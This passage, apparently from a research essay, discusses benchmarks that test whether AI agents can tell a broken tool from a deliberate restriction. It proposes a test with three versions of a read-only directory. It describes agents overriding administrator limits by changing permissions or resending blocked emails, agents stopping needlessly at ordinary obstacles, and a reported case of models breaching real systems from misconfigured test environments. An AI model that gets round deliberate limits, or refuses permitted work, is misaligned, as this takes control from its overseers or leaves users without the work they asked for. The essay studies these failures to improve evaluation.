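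The same action could count as a success in one study and a failure in the other. Jha and colleagues list changes to access permissions among unsafe behaviours, while Singh and colleagues use restoring write access as an example of adaptation. The judgement should depend on whether the agent had the authority to change the permission, which neither the error message nor the finished work shows.

### The same obstacle as a fault and as a limit

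AgentAbstain does not settle this question. When a tool fails, Liu and colleagues expect the agent to stop only if it has no safe alternative. For example, if the tool for forwarding emails breaks, the agent should read the message and send its contents as a new email. That is reasonable if the tool is broken, but a company might have disabled forwarding to keep certain messages internal, and sending a copy would then defeat the purpose. Other pairs include limits that someone clearly set, such as files with a "do not delete" tag. However, the task the agent should carry out in those pairs has no obstacle, so the agent never has to distinguish a limit from a fault that looks the same.

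Singh and colleagues suggest building environments that test whether agents respect access boundaries around honeypots, which are bait that an agent should leave alone. Liu and colleagues suggest basing future tasks on real policies, such as approval procedures and privacy rules. Neither suggestion includes pairing a fault with a limit that looks identical. That idea is an inference from what existing tests leave out, and its practical value is untested.

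For the read-only directory, such a test would need three versions with the same instruction:

1. The agent can write to the directory as usual.
2. A failed update has made the directory read-only. The system log records the failure, and the agent has permission to repair it.
3. An administrator has made the directory read-only. The system log records the decision and the reason.

The second and third versions return the same error message, and the same command would get past it. Three simple rules for an agent would then produce different results:

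| Agent's rule | No obstacle | Fault | Deliberate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get past every obstacle | passes | passes | fails |
| Stop at every obstacle | passes | fails | passes |
| Find out what caused the obstacle | passes | passes | passes |

AGNI compares the first two situations, so an agent that gets past every obstacle would have a perfect score. AgentAbstain's pairs are closer to the first and third, so an agent that stops at anything unusual could do very well. Using both benchmarks would not fully solve the problem, because an agent could learn to work around error messages and stop at warning labels without considering why an obstacle was there. If the fault and the limit produced identical error messages, that agent would treat them alike and fail one of them.

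The agent must be able to reach the evidence about the cause without first getting past the obstacle. Both versions should have a log entry of similar length in the same place, or the agent could learn that any entry means "stop". A tester could add a version without an explanation, in which the right response is to ask whenever a mistake would be serious. A real or simulated person would need to answer. Testers also have to check that the environment is what they think it is. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations' systems during security tests, because a configuration error had connected supposedly isolated test environments to the internet.

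The scoring should cover the agent's actions as well as its final message. An agent that unlocks the directory, saves its file and locks the directory again has still overridden the administrator. An agent that leaves the lock alone should complete what it can of the task and report what it left undone. The version without an obstacle is a control, since leaving the lock alone is not evidence of restraint if the agent couldn't have done the task anyway.

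A joint score for the fault and the limit treats an unnecessary stop and an overridden limit as equally serious. In practice, one may waste a few minutes and the other several days of work, so testers should also publish the two failure rates separately. An organisation could then weight each rate by how much harm that failure would cause it and by how often its obstacles are deliberate.
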